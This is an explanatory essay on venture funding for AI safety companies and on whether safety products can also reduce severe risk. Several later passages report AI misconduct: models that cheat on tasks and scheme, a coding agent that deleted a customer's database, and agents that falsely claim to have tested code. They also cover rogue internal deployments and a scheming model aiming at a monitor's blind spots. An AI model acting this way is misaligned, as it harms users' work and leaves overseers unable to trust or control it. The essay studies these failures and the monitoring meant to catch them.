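# Venture capital for AI security and societal resilience: can safety companies serve both investors and the public?

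## Safety companies and the venture funds that back them

A safety company is a for-profit company whose main product reduces the risks of artificial intelligence. These risks may come from accidents, misuse, or misaligned behaviour, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Customers may be banks, hospitals, governments, or frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Investors have funded safety companies since about 2021, and have put in much more money since 2024. A few venture funds now specialise in them.

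These investors hope that one product can both earn a profit and protect the public. This is plausible when the customer would bear the harm, as when a bank pays to keep thieves out of its chatbot. It is much less obvious for severe risks, which are harms too large for any single company to pay for, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI. For example, most of the people a product would protect from a pandemic never buy it.

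### Safety, security, assurance and resilience

People in the field use four labels loosely for this work. AI safety, in the narrow sense, is the effort to make AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, behave as their makers intend. Apollo Research is one example. DNV, a Norwegian certification company that invests in the field, describes Apollo's work as detecting and reducing deceptive or manipulative behaviour in AI models.

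AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers, and protecting everyone else from attacks that people make with AI. HiddenLayer, an Austin company, sells software that guards a business's AI systems while they run. As Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reported, it will use new money to secure AI agents that write code. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions.)

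AI assurance means measuring, testing and certifying AI systems so that others can rely on them. The AI Underwriting Company, for example, develops insurance standards for agents so that businesses can deploy them with more confidence. Societal resilience is society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm caused by AI or by people using it. Red Queen Bio works on societal resilience by developing defences against biological threats.

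The categories of safety company overlap. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, a page for applicants to a research training programme, sets out the interests of Halcyon, an investor in the field. Halcyon puts the protection of a model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model) under cybersecurity, and tests of a model's biological dangers under biosecurity. Juniper Ventures invests only in assurance, but it counts energy, hardware, audits, guardrails, authentication, insurance and policy as parts of it, according to MATS's *Juniper Ventures*. An outsider can therefore learn little from a company's label about which risks it lowers. For example, AI security includes both a filter that stops a shop's chatbot leaking customer records and secure storage for the weights of a frontier model.

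### How a venture fund works

A venture fund pools money to buy shares in young companies, and usually runs for about ten years. Most of the money comes from limited partners, which are outside investors such as foundations, companies and pension funds. They let the fund's managers choose the investments. DNV became a limited partner in Juniper's second fund when it committed $2.5 million.

The managers, or general partners, usually receive a yearly fee of about 2 percent of what the limited partners have committed, plus about 20 percent of the profits once the limited partners have their money back. Juniper has not published its terms, but on the usual ones DNV's commitment would bring the managers about $50,000 a year regardless of how the fund performed, plus a fifth of any gain.

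Companies raise venture capital in rounds. Pre-seed and seed rounds pay for a first product, a Series A pays for selling it more widely, and a Series B pays for larger-scale growth. Companies are hard to value at the earliest stage, so investors often use a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity". The investor pays now and receives shares when a later round sets a price. A cap sets the maximum valuation at which the money converts into shares. The Safe AI Fund (SAIF) invests $100,000 with a cap of $10 million, which gives it 1 percent of the company or somewhat more before the new investors come in.

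Getting from seed to Series A has become harder. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) cites figures from the investment firm DataTribe showing that founders once expected to need about $1 million in annual recurring revenue before a Series A, while a strong round now takes closer to $3 million. The number of Series A rounds has stayed roughly flat since early 2025 while more companies have raised seed money, so more companies are competing for about the same number of rounds. These figures cover all industries, and nothing suggests that safety companies find it easier to raise a Series A.

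Investors get their money back only at an exit, when another company buys the start-up or its shares are listed on a stock market, which can take a decade. Most start-ups return little or nothing, so a fund depends on a few very large successes. An AI testing firm that earned a steady $2 million a year might do a lot of good but would still return too little for a venture fund.

A grantmaker, unlike a venture fund, receives no shares and can pay for work that will never have a customer. But it expects no money back, so the total it can give depends on its donors. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years one of the standard sources of small grants for AI safety, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds. These were worth just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. HiddenLayer's latest funding round alone raised nearly three times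 the fund's total grantmaking over that period.

### From Anthropic to the boom of 2026

The first companies to raise large sums in the name of AI safety were developers that trained their own models. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to research on AI risk, led its first round. Conjecture, a London start-up working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the ends people intend), followed in 2022, the same year HiddenLayer began. Anthropic has since become a frontier developer, so safety companies now deal with it as a customer, rival and investor. Some of its early shareholders were charities. The EA Forum post *Macroscopic Ventures* describes one, a nonprofit that bought into Anthropic's Series A and Series B and gave about $30 million in grants in 2025.

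Late in 2023, Eric Ho published a list of ideas for for-profit alignment companies. Ho had co-founded the recruiting company RippleMatch and left it that year out of concern about catastrophic risk from AI. His ideas included software for testing language models and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), auditing, monitoring, security agents for personal devices, and tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Part of his reasoning was that venture money can grow a company faster than donors can. He also guessed, based on finance and cybersecurity, that a mid to high single-digit percentage of all spending on AI would go to risk and compliance.

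Ho also saw weaknesses. An evaluation business would have to compete with nonprofits that worked for free, and he thought red-teaming for frontier developers was a small market, though one with large contracts. He expected that many of these companies would have to start with short-term problems and work towards long-term ones. Much of the later argument over safety companies is about whether they ever get to the long-term problems. Ho went on to co-found Goodfire, an interpretability company, which raised a $150 million Series B in February 2026 with Juniper among its investors, according to NeuronFeed's *Juniper Ventures*.

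Among specialised investors, Juniper launched its first fund in 2024 and SAIF opened in April 2025. Frontier developers also took part. The directory *Founder Toolkit* lists the Anthology Fund, $100 million that the venture firm Menlo Ventures invests together with Anthropic, partly in "trust and safety tooling".

Large general-purpose venture funds entered the field in 2026. Corma, which trains AI models to defend against cyberattacks, launched publicly in August with $60 million from Sequoia and Khosla Ventures (Forlini, 2026, *Corma raises $60M from Sequoia, Khosla Ventures*). By mid-November it had raised another $125 million (Deutscher, 2026, *Corma raises $125M to train cybersecurity-optimized foundation models*). In the third quarter, AI security made up more than a third of all US seed deals in cybersecurity, by DataTribe's count in Zorz. But the number of cybersecurity seed deals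 fell slightly for the second quarter in a row, and most of the AI security companies among them were working on ways to secure AI agents, protection that ordinary businesses already need. The share therefore shows strong demand for that kind of protection but is almost no evidence of demand for other kinds.

### The specialised investors

Halcyon began as a nonprofit and added a fund later, according to Shaughnessy's (2025) podcast notes, *Mike McCormick*. Its founder, Mike McCormick, was a partner at a venture firm managing more than $1 billion. Since 2022 he has given grants, invested and helped to start organisations in what MATS's *Mike McCormick* calls "AI security and global resilience". The podcast notes cite Goodfire as a case where Halcyon's career grants supported interpretability research. McCormick's career profile, *Mike Mccormick*, lists Goodfire as an investment, along with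 Gray Swan, Softmax, Lucid Computing, Haize Labs and Musubi, though some of these investments predate the fund. Fundable's *Halcyon Futures* lists Red Queen Bio as a holding.

Halcyon's nonprofit side is small. It had $2.1 million of revenue in 2024 and made three grants totalling $185,000, according to Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc*, which uses the nonprofit's tax filing. It presumably supports founders mostly with time, introductions and help with hiring. Founder Lodge quotes McCormick as saying that in two years Halcyon helped founders launch more than 20 organisations and raise over $300 million in follow-on funding. That money came from others, and the total includes whatever the founders would have raised without Halcyon's help. Halcyon Ventures, the fund, has not published its size.

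Juniper has the narrowest stated remit, investing only in AI assurance, though it defines assurance broadly. Its first fund backed Haize Labs, which stress-tests language models. Its second started with Apollo Research, Alien Labs (verifying the identity of people and AI agents) and Workshop Labs (private AI for people with sensitive data), according to DNV. DNV invested its $2.5 million under a wider mandate to invest in AI assurance. As a certification company, it has its own reasons to want a market for AI assurance, which makes it a more natural limited partner than a pension fund. The total size of the second fund is unpublished.

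SAIF is Geoff Ralston's venture fund. Ralston was president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator from 2019 to 2022. In *Accelerating Safely*, he asked for companies that would improve information security, help consumers spot disinformation, make advanced models better aligned or easier to interpret, forecast better than people can, or give early warning of new pathogens. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he names three holdings: Lucid Computing, which uses cryptography to prove where in the world an AI model is running; the AI Underwriting Company; and Chimera Cybersecurity, which defends small businesses. Ralston would not tell McKay, in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, the fund's size, its backers or how many companies it planned to support.

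Lionheart and Mythos invest only partly in safety. Lionheart invests at pre-seed and seed in AI and in mental health, including psychedelic medicine, and usually joins rounds that others lead. F4 Fund's *Lionheart Ventures* lists investments in Anthropic and Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, alongside a meditation app, an astrology app and a scooter company. Lionheart had raised $10 million for its second fund by May 2026, with no public target. Mythos Ventures announced a first fund of $14 million for early-stage companies that more advanced AI will not make obsolete. "Prosocial technologies" was one of the fund's three themes, and Mythos promised to analyse risk before investing. The first investments it named were an AI research assistant, a maker of stone-carving robots and a property-valuation company.

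One of Mythos's backers is Metaplanet, Tallinn's own investment firm. It is unusual in having a single limited partner, according to AI Ecosystem's *Metaplanet Investors*, and in being "evergreen", meaning that it has no date by which it must sell its holdings and return the money. Metaplanet says that it had backed more than 150 start-ups by 2023, with most of the money going to science-heavy projects. It says it also funds non-commercial research on existential risk, which an investor answerable to one person is free to do. Tallinn has combined investment and philanthropy before, with a gift to a technology company in which he had earlier invested (Fortune, 2020).

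Of the five firms that raise money from outsiders, only Lionheart and Mythos have a published figure, and each is smaller than the median Series A round, which Zorz puts at $17.4 million for the first three quarters of 2026. If the other firms are of similar size, the specialists can help a safety company get started, but by its Series B the company will depend mostly on investors with no particular commitment to safety.

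### Programmes that create companies

Some programmes start earlier still, with people who have no company yet. Matt Clifford, who had advised the British government on setting up its AI Safety Institute, ran one in London in 2024 for Entrepreneurs First, an investor that pays people while they look for a co-founder and an idea. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) describes its theme as "defensive acceleration", or def/acc, which means responding to dangerous technology by building better protective technology, from pandemic detection to cyber defence. Participants got a 12-week stipend. If Entrepreneurs First then invested, it paid $125,000 for 8 percent of the company and another $125,000 on a SAFE that takes on the best terms any later SAFE investor gets.

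The venture firm Fifty Years (50Y) says the AI track of its 5050 programme charges no fees and takes no equity from researchers who want to turn their work into a company. Its partner in Britain is a public agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Over two British cohorts, 86 scientists and engineers founded 26 companies, which have raised more than £7.75 million, according to ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years*. These companies span deep technology, and only some of them work on AI safety. The head of 50Y's British operation says ARIA's support let the firm start there about five years sooner.

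Seldon Lab, a San Francisco accelerator for AI security and assurance, combines private and charitable money more thoroughly than any of the others. It is a for-profit public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. It has taken private investment and a $53,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away mostly Tallinn's money. Seldon buys stakes in companies, and for its second batch, in early 2026, it offered backers a stake in Seldon itself through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) on Manifund, a charitable funding platform. Any returns go to the backer's balance on the platform.

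The companies in Seldon's first batch, which included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, raised over $10 million and made sales to Anthropic and xAI. When a commenter asked how much of this would have happened without Seldon, its co-founder Esben Kran credited the accelerator with at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies' rounds and with the success of Workshop Labs' round. Apart from the Workshop Labs round, that is a small fraction of the total raised. Seldon also lists some companies "drift[ing] away from safety-critical problems" among the most likely ways for the programme to fail.

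The same few people are involved in many of these funds and companies. Kran is a partner at Juniper, and Juniper's co-founder Nick Fitz advises Seldon. Ralston was the keynote guest at Seldon's second demo day, and SAIF and Halcyon both hold stakes in Lucid Computing. Ralston and Clifford both invested in Asymmetric's January 2026 pre-seed round, and Startup Intros' *Halcyon Ventures* lists Asymmetric among Halcyon's investments. A small group can move quickly and spot a weak idea early. But when five specialist investors back a young company, their support may reflect a single shared opinion, and where grants paid for the founders' first months, a successful seed round is weak evidence that a market for safety exists.

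Catalyze Impact works with both donors and investors and lets founders choose between them. Its first incubation programme, held in London in the winter of 2024–25, was open to for-profit and nonprofit founders and produced eleven organisations. Catalyze Impact now runs one circle for donors who can give at least $15,000 a year and another for investors with at least $20,000. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety, also accepts both for-profits and nonprofits in its incubator, but it tells applicants in *Incubator Week* that a nonprofit is in many cases the best fit, and that the incentives for doing good and for growing a business line up well "in rare cases".

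## The case that AI safety can be a profitable business

Geoff Ralston of SAIF complains that people in parts of Silicon Valley dismiss anyone who cares about safety as an enemy of progress, and he thinks the simplest way to change their minds is to "make safety profitable". About five billion passengers a year board aeroplanes without worrying because decades of careful work have made flying safe. Companies do business online because a cybersecurity industry, which he values at $300 billion, keeps their systems secure enough for customers and partners to rely on. He expects that people will likewise give important work to AI only if they trust it, so anyone who can make it trustworthy has something to sell. Under this argument, investors need not be altruists, since they can pursue returns and wider adoption will follow as a side effect.

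### Aviation and cybersecurity

Ralston credits aviation's safety record to innovation and hard work and leaves out regulators. But a US airline cannot carry passengers in an aircraft type the Federal Aviation Administration has not certified, public investigators publish the causes of crashes, and airlines owe damages to the families of passengers who die. Airlines would have had commercial reasons to avoid crashes anyway, and nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement the law produced. Still, aviation is an example of safety being profitable in an industry where the law requires every competitor to provide it, which is a narrower claim than Ralston's. Aircraft makers and airlines also did much of the safety work themselves, so aviation is poor evidence that a separate safety start-up can prosper.

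Cybersecurity is a closer match because independent companies sell it on a large scale. Marius Hobbhahn, in *The case for AGI safety products*, puts IT security at about 5 to 10 percent of the IT market and thinks AI safety could plausibly reach a similar share. The essay *Why AI safety should be for profit* (2026) says cybersecurity grew because breaches became expensive and companies paid to prevent them. Some of that cost is direct, such as stolen money and halted operations, but the law added to it. Since 2003 California has required companies to tell customers when someone steals their data, and the European Union's privacy law allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

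The same essay argues that AI companies, too, act on safety mainly under legal and financial pressure. For example, xAI restricted image generation in its Grok chatbot after California's attorney general opened an investigation into sexualised pictures of real people, and Character.AI announced new safety features only after families sued. These cases are hand-picked, but they fit the history of cybersecurity better than Ralston's account does.

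The comparison therefore holds best for harms that the customer suffers or can be sued for. It also depends on buyers seeing such harms often enough to take them seriously. Companies that have never had a breach have read about many at other companies, but there is no record of losses from AI-engineered pandemics.

### Alignment that pays for itself

AE Studio, a software consultancy with a team of alignment researchers, argues that developers may want alignment for commercial reasons. Researchers often call the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one the "alignment tax". AE Studio's *The case for a negative alignment tax* raises the possibility that this cost is below zero, because alignment makes the system more capable.

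AE Studio's main example in *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* (2025) is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give highly rated ones. Researchers developed RLHF as an alignment technique. According to AE Studio, virtually all the leading developers now use it because their models could not compete otherwise. The firm compares this with solar power, whose price fell from $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30.

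Solar power is an awkward example for an argument about markets, because AE Studio credits the fall in price partly to government policy and wants government to fund neglected alignment research as well. RLHF is also an awkward example, because it is the best-known alignment technique to have been commercially successful, but AE Studio expects it to work less well as models improve. AE Studio conceded in the same essay that such methods are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and it now says that RLHF shapes how a model behaves without aligning "the model underneath".

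AE Studio is looking for kinds of alignment that make a model more capable, so that developers will keep them as the model improves. If it found one, developers would probably adopt it without much persuasion, but they might do so without buying anything from a safety company, as they did with RLHF. The firm's alignment team describes itself as "independent and grant-funded".

### The argument from BlueDot

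The fullest version of the case is *AI Safety Needs Startups* (2026), which Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes wrote for BlueDot Impact. They start by conceding that markets are "terrible at pricing safety", and argue that companies are still the best available means of spreading it. Both have a stake in the answer, since Mawby is building a safety company and Landes works for BlueDot, although BlueDot's own advice to applicants is more cautious. Their argument has six main premises:

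- Revenue shows whether anyone wants the work.
- A product spreads further than a paper.
- Venture capital is larger than philanthropy, quicker to raise and spread among more funders.
- Equity attracts staff whom nonprofits cannot hire.
- Companies placed throughout the AI supply chain can catch failures that developers miss.
- Once a company can buy a safeguard, a government can require it.

### Revenue and reach

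Mawby and Landes say that grantmakers and fellow researchers can keep a project going for years because they like the theory behind it, while a company without customers soon has to change or close. The experience of Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs AI safety hackathons and research programmes, supports their low opinion of grants as feedback. In 2025 it was running out of money and needed $954,800 to keep eight staff for a year. Replying to the forum post *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, Apart said that its assessor at the Long-Term Future Fund had rated its application second-highest, but that the fund was too short of money to pay. Apart had also been surprised by how much personal anecdotes mattered to funders. A researcher learns little about the quality of the work from decisions like these.

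Revenue is better evidence, but only that the customer values the product. A bank may buy a monitoring tool to reduce leaks or just to have a document to show its regulator, and the seller receives the same payment either way. A lack of sales is ambiguous too. Mawby and Landes suggest that people may not know about the product, may not think it is worth the money, or may not want it at all. For severe risks, another possible reason is that the people who would benefit are not the customers.

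They add that companies at least fail visibly, by going bankrupt, while unused research fails without anyone noticing. This is true of companies that cannot sell their product, but a company that sells plenty of software without lowering any serious risk can also fail at its mission without anyone noticing.

Safety products can reach people whom research does not, because an executive can approve a purchase without understanding the research or believing in the risk. Mawby and Landes cite WhatsApp, which gave billions of people end-to-end encryption that cryptographers had already worked out. They also cite Apple, which stores fingerprint and face data on a separate chip, and Volvo, which developed the three-point seat belt. But these were large companies adding protection to products that people already bought for other reasons, and Volvo made its patent freely available. The examples are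 better evidence for persuading a frontier developer to build in a safeguard than for founding a start-up.

Free research can also be widely used. Neuronpedia, a set of open-source interpretability tools, got its first funding in 2023, a $2,500 grant. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since used the tools, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*.

### Money and staff

Mawby and Landes estimate that venture investors put about $190 billion into AI in 2025. They point out that one company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. But Flapping Airplanes is a general AI research company, so its round is very weak evidence of how much money is available for safety.

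Apart Research's *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* similarly compared $67 billion a year of investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. A reader objected that much of the $67 billion must already pay for reliability, security and monitoring. Apart agreed, and said its main point was that the safety field made too little use of commercial markets.

Philanthropy has grown quickly since then. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projects that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) will increase its AI safety grants from $400 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026, Longview from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, was bigger than Goodfire's Series B. Manifund now worries that the field will struggle to find enough good projects and enough people able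 to choose between them. Venture capital is still far larger in total, but a founder with a good research plan and no customers has better alternatives to it than a year ago.

Mawby and Landes make a stronger case that charitable money comes from too few people. Apart's community-building work depended mostly on three funders. *Why AI safety should be for profit* gives the example of the FTX Future Fund, which gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months and then collapsed in 2022. The new money may not come from a much wider range of sources. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the two main channels for it. Much of it also depends on the value of AI companies. The Next Web cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold roughly $370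 billion in philanthropic assets.

But venture investors' enthusiasm for AI start-ups presumably depends on those valuations too. And because there are few specialist investors, a company benefits from having many possible funders mostly after it has sales to show them.

Safety companies can attract staff with equity, which nonprofits cannot offer. This is less of an advantage over frontier developers, whose shares have made many employees rich. Mawby and Landes also expect people who make money from one safety company to fund or found others. The philanthropic wealth at Anthropic suggests that this can happen on an enormous scale, but that wealth came from building frontier models.

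### The supply chain and the law

When someone pays by card, the request passes through the shop's terminal, a payment processor and the card network before it reaches the customer's bank. Only the bank releases the money, but the earlier steps need fraud checks too. Mawby and Landes see AI in the same way. A user's request may pass through filters, routing software and monitoring tools as well as the developer's own safeguards, and an agent's action may go through several companies' services before it takes effect. AI is mostly used in businesses, governments and consumer apps, where a company working directly in that setting may see failures that the developer cannot.

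I find no weakness in this argument for misuse and everyday accidents.

It covers much less of the danger that arises before a model reaches customers. If a thief copied a model's weights, or a misaligned model acted against the developer that trained it, no bank's filter could detect it. A safety company can work on those problems only if the developer gives it access.

The last premise is that customers buy safety products before laws require them. Seat belts fit this pattern. Volvo introduced its three-point belt in 1959, and US rules required belts in new cars from 1968. Once a product is on sale, companies can no longer object that compliance is impossible. But a law can also come first and create the market. Apart Research expected new AI laws to create much of the demand for auditing and monitoring, as European privacy law had done for compliance services. Mawby and Landes present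 start-ups as an alternative to writing white papers and hoping that governments will regulate, but if Apart is right, some of those start-ups will also have to wait for regulation.

### Mission drift and neglected markets

Mission drift is a gradual move from the work that most improves safety to the work that earns the most money. Mawby and Landes accept that many safety start-ups will drift, some into making AI more capable, but they call drift "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was poor. A company that needs revenue has to notice that it is working on the wrong problem sooner than a grant-funded team, which can spend years on it.

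The market does correct some mistakes. If a start-up builds a detector for a fault that newer models no longer have, customers stop buying, the company moves on, and everyone is better off. But suppose a start-up builds a tool to catch agents deceiving their users, and finds that customers will pay twice as much for a dashboard that tracks what the agents cost to run. The founders get the same signal from the market in both cases, but following it improves safety only in the first. To tell the cases apart, they need a measure of risk that does not come from sales.

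Apart Research sets a stricter test in *Can startups be impactful in AI safety* (2024). It expects good results from start-ups that have a profit incentive "completely aligned" with improving safety, have deep technical expertise, and do not compete with the developers of advanced AI. Few companies could fully meet the first condition. Apart also advises founders to take investment late, keep control, and sort out their incentives before they grow. It was "cautiously optimistic" after a start-up hackathon that drew 101 sign-ups and 11 final entries, though ideas from one weekend are weak evidence about companies. Apart has remained a nonprofit, and describes Seldon, which its co-founder Esben Kran went on to build, as a "for-profit sister organization".

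Mawby and Landes also answer the objection that if safety were profitable, someone would already be selling it. They point out that online payments had existed since the 1990s, but developers had no really convenient way to accept them until Stripe arrived in 2010. People had sent messages online since the 1980s, but Slack appeared only in 2013. Markets can therefore leave profitable gaps open for years. But Stripe and Slack are famous because they succeeded, and both sold convenience to the people who paid for it. Some gaps in AI safety may be similar, and a determined founder could fill them. Others may exist because nobody has enough reason to pay, even for a better product.

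### What Ralston concedes

Ralston says purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to fix some dangers: existential threats from misaligned systems, authoritarian governments entrenching themselves through surveillance, and the breakdown of a shared sense of reality. He argues that these need public investment, international cooperation and sustained research.

His own work has since moved in that direction. By August 2026 SAIF had invested in nearly 30 companies, but his team had become "a little less optimistic" that it was making a difference and had begun focusing more on catastrophic risks, according to TIME's *Geoff Ralston* (2026). That year Ralston, one of the leading advocates of profitable safety, also launched a nonprofit to help develop the Bio Action Plan, which calls for $2.5 billion in philanthropic funding over five years to defend against engineered pathogens. The plan is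 based on the view that most of the defensive technologies already exist but still need fast, coordinated deployment, as MATS's *Geoff Ralston, Charlie Petty* explains.

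## The case for companies only where the product also lowers severe risk

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, supports safety companies only if their profitable products also make much more capable future AI safer. In January 2026, as Apollo became a public benefit corporation, he argued that some products, which he calls AGI safety products, can do both. Where profit and safety diverge, he thinks starting a company is "actively" bad because its incentives draw people away from more useful work.

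AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. Hobbhahn uses the term more specifically for a system that can automate AI safety research, for example by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months or longer. He says his arguments are less clear for superintelligence, so they are less useful to readers who mainly fear systems far beyond human ability.

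An AGI safety product has to be profitable, and Hobbhahn sets four other requirements:

- It speeds up safety work directly, and by more than it speeds up AI in general.
- Its makers have a clear hypothesis about why it would still help with AGI.
- It makes the use of frontier agents safer, for example by monitoring them.
- Improving it for the customer also improves safety at the frontier.

The last requirement is the hardest to keep meeting, because customers' requests change as a company grows. Hobbhahn thinks testing, agent monitoring, interpretability, red-teaming and computer security can all meet the requirements, and he names Goodfire, Gray Swan and the AI Underwriting Company among his examples.

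### The four arguments

Hobbhahn first argues that customers in some fields now want nearly the same things as people who worry about extreme risks. He dates the change to late 2024, when researchers began to see "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted. Some models cheated on tasks, and some schemed, meaning they pursued hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Ordinary users have had trouble too. For example, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database. Both customers like this one and safety researchers want to know when an agent is exceeding its instructions.

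The second argument is that the market for AI safety could be large. As AI takes over more of the economy, its human overseers will need tools to keep it safe. Hobbhahn compares AI safety with IT security, and the low end of his comparison puts safety at 5 percent of the AI economy. If AI made up a fifth of the economy, safety would then be 1 percent of the whole economy. He accepts that this share could be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy, or much higher if safety is the only thing holding capable systems back. He also observes that companies and governments, rather than nonprofits, lead almost every field. Since large safety companies will probably emerge anyway, he wants people who understand extreme risks to run them.

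The third argument is that automated safety research needs capital. Hobbhahn expects software to take over most of the work of designing tests, attacking models and watching agents. More computing power would then improve safety, as in his example of an automated red team that searches a wider range of attacks. In January he thought these systems still needed too much human help, but that people would be able to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027. He guessed that venture investors provide money faster than donors do.

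This argument has become weaker as philanthropy has grown, since Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone was larger than the top of his range.

The fourth argument is that people who care about severe risks shouldn't leave profitable AGI safety products to ordinary entrepreneurs. Hobbhahn argues that the market would take years to form by itself and that few people understand AGI safety well enough to build for it. A company that waits for customers to report a problem will also be too late if the first occurrence is a catastrophe.

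The 2026 funding boom shows that the market for agent security formed faster than he expected, but his reply is still good for failures that no customer has suffered yet.

### Transfer

Transfer is the degree to which work on today's systems and customers' problems also reduces severe risk from later systems. Hobbhahn calls it "load-bearing", and his argument depends on two kinds of it.

Whether today's safety products will work on future AI depends on how closely it resembles today's. Hobbhahn expects the first systems that can automate AI research to be transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. He expects developers to train them on huge amounts of data and then, by trial and error, on longer and longer tasks. There may be breakthroughs in memory and in learning on the job, but he does not expect them to change the basic design. If he is right, software for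 testing AI would need only modest changes. Much of computer security would need none, because it depends more on what a system can access than on how it works inside.

The pace of progress supports his argument. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, September 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. The sooner AI automates research, the less time there is to replace today's systems with a different kind.

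But a system can keep the same design and still become harder to check. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, has found that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Hobbhahn told the Senate much the same about the tools for detecting misaligned AI. His company, Apollo Research, expects future models to be much harder to align than current ones, and concedes in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

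How well a product works on future agents therefore varies. A limit on which files an agent may open should also work for a more capable agent, if the agent can't bypass it. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning could lose much of its value if that reasoning becomes unreadable or misleading. Hobbhahn responds that agents will probably keep using English and code to interact with other software for longer than their reasoning stays readable, so a monitor could still check what they do.

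Transfer across problems means that a method for catching ordinary failures also catches dangerous ones. Hobbhahn gives two reasons to expect it in some fields. The first is that sometimes the obstacle is the lack of a method. Once researchers can reliably see what a model is computing, they can look for leaked data or for scheming. The second is that sometimes the same defence works against both problems. For example, access controls that stop a dishonest employee from copying files also restrict a misaligned model.

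The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) similarly finds that many of the same tools work on both misaligned models and models compromised by an attacker. But it adds that misalignment can arise in training, without any attacker. A company that looks only for intruders would miss this kind of misalignment.

If commercial safety work transfers poorly to severe risk, the other arguments fail as well. A huge market for AI safety would then produce rich companies that prevent only ordinary losses. Investors would fund the automation of work that does not bear on severe risk, and the founders' understanding of that risk would hardly affect what they sold. Hobbhahn accepts this, saying that people who think AGI safety depends on a theoretical breakthrough should not find his case convincing.

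### A monitor for coding agents

Hobbhahn considers agent monitoring the clearest case of an AGI safety product, and Apollo now sells Watcher, a monitor for coding agents. Suppose a software firm buys it.

A firm that uses AI agents wants to stop them from leaking data, deleting code or taking its service offline. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that the Watcher monitor catches 93 percent of high-severity failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of harmless actions, and adds 3 to 5 percent to the cost of the agents. A firm that spends $1 million a year on agents would pay another $30,000 to $50,000, which is well worth it if the monitor prevents one serious outage. The monitor serves the customer well, but an outage at one firm is not a severe risk.

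Apollo's monitoring team works on failures that range from leaked secrets to scheming. In the job advertisement *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, the company lists deception and attempts to undermine oversight among the behaviours its monitor, Watcher, targets, and says that many organisations now use the product. Customers have their own reasons to want some of this monitoring, since an agent that falsely claims to have tested its code costs them money. The same habit would be dangerous in an agent doing safety research.

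The firm's interests start to differ from the public's when Apollo decides what to improve. False alarms interrupt work, and at a rate of 1 percent, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day would set off ten. The firm will want fewer alarms and a lower price, and Apollo already offers a "Lite" version that costs less and is slightly less accurate. The firm can probably tolerate a monitor that misses 7 percent of failures, because most failures are accidents. But a scheming model would look for the actions that the monitor is worst at catching, and the monitor might miss far more than 7 percent of those. Making the monitor reliable against such a model takes research that a typical software firm has little reason to pay for.

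Severe risk may also arise somewhere that this customer's monitor cannot see. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. In a July post on X, quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Hobbhahn wrote that a smart misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal testing, so release to the public is "no longer the important barrier". *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) explains that AI monitors, often built from the developers' own models, now provide the main oversight of agents inside these companies.

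So selling Watcher to a software firm does little directly about the risk that worries Hobbhahn most. The sale helps if a frontier developer then uses what Apollo learns from the firm's agents. Apollo plans for this by having its research and product teams work together and by publishing findings so that developers can improve their own monitors. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post who was thinking of starting a similar business saw the same opportunity, because monitors could collect many reproducible examples of misalignment from real work. But those examples might contain customers' private code, and the commenter knew of no easy way to share them.

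Apollo also works on the problem directly, and six of its staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI assessing models. This work is valuable, but it does not depend on selling monitors to software firms, except perhaps for the money and experience that those sales provide.

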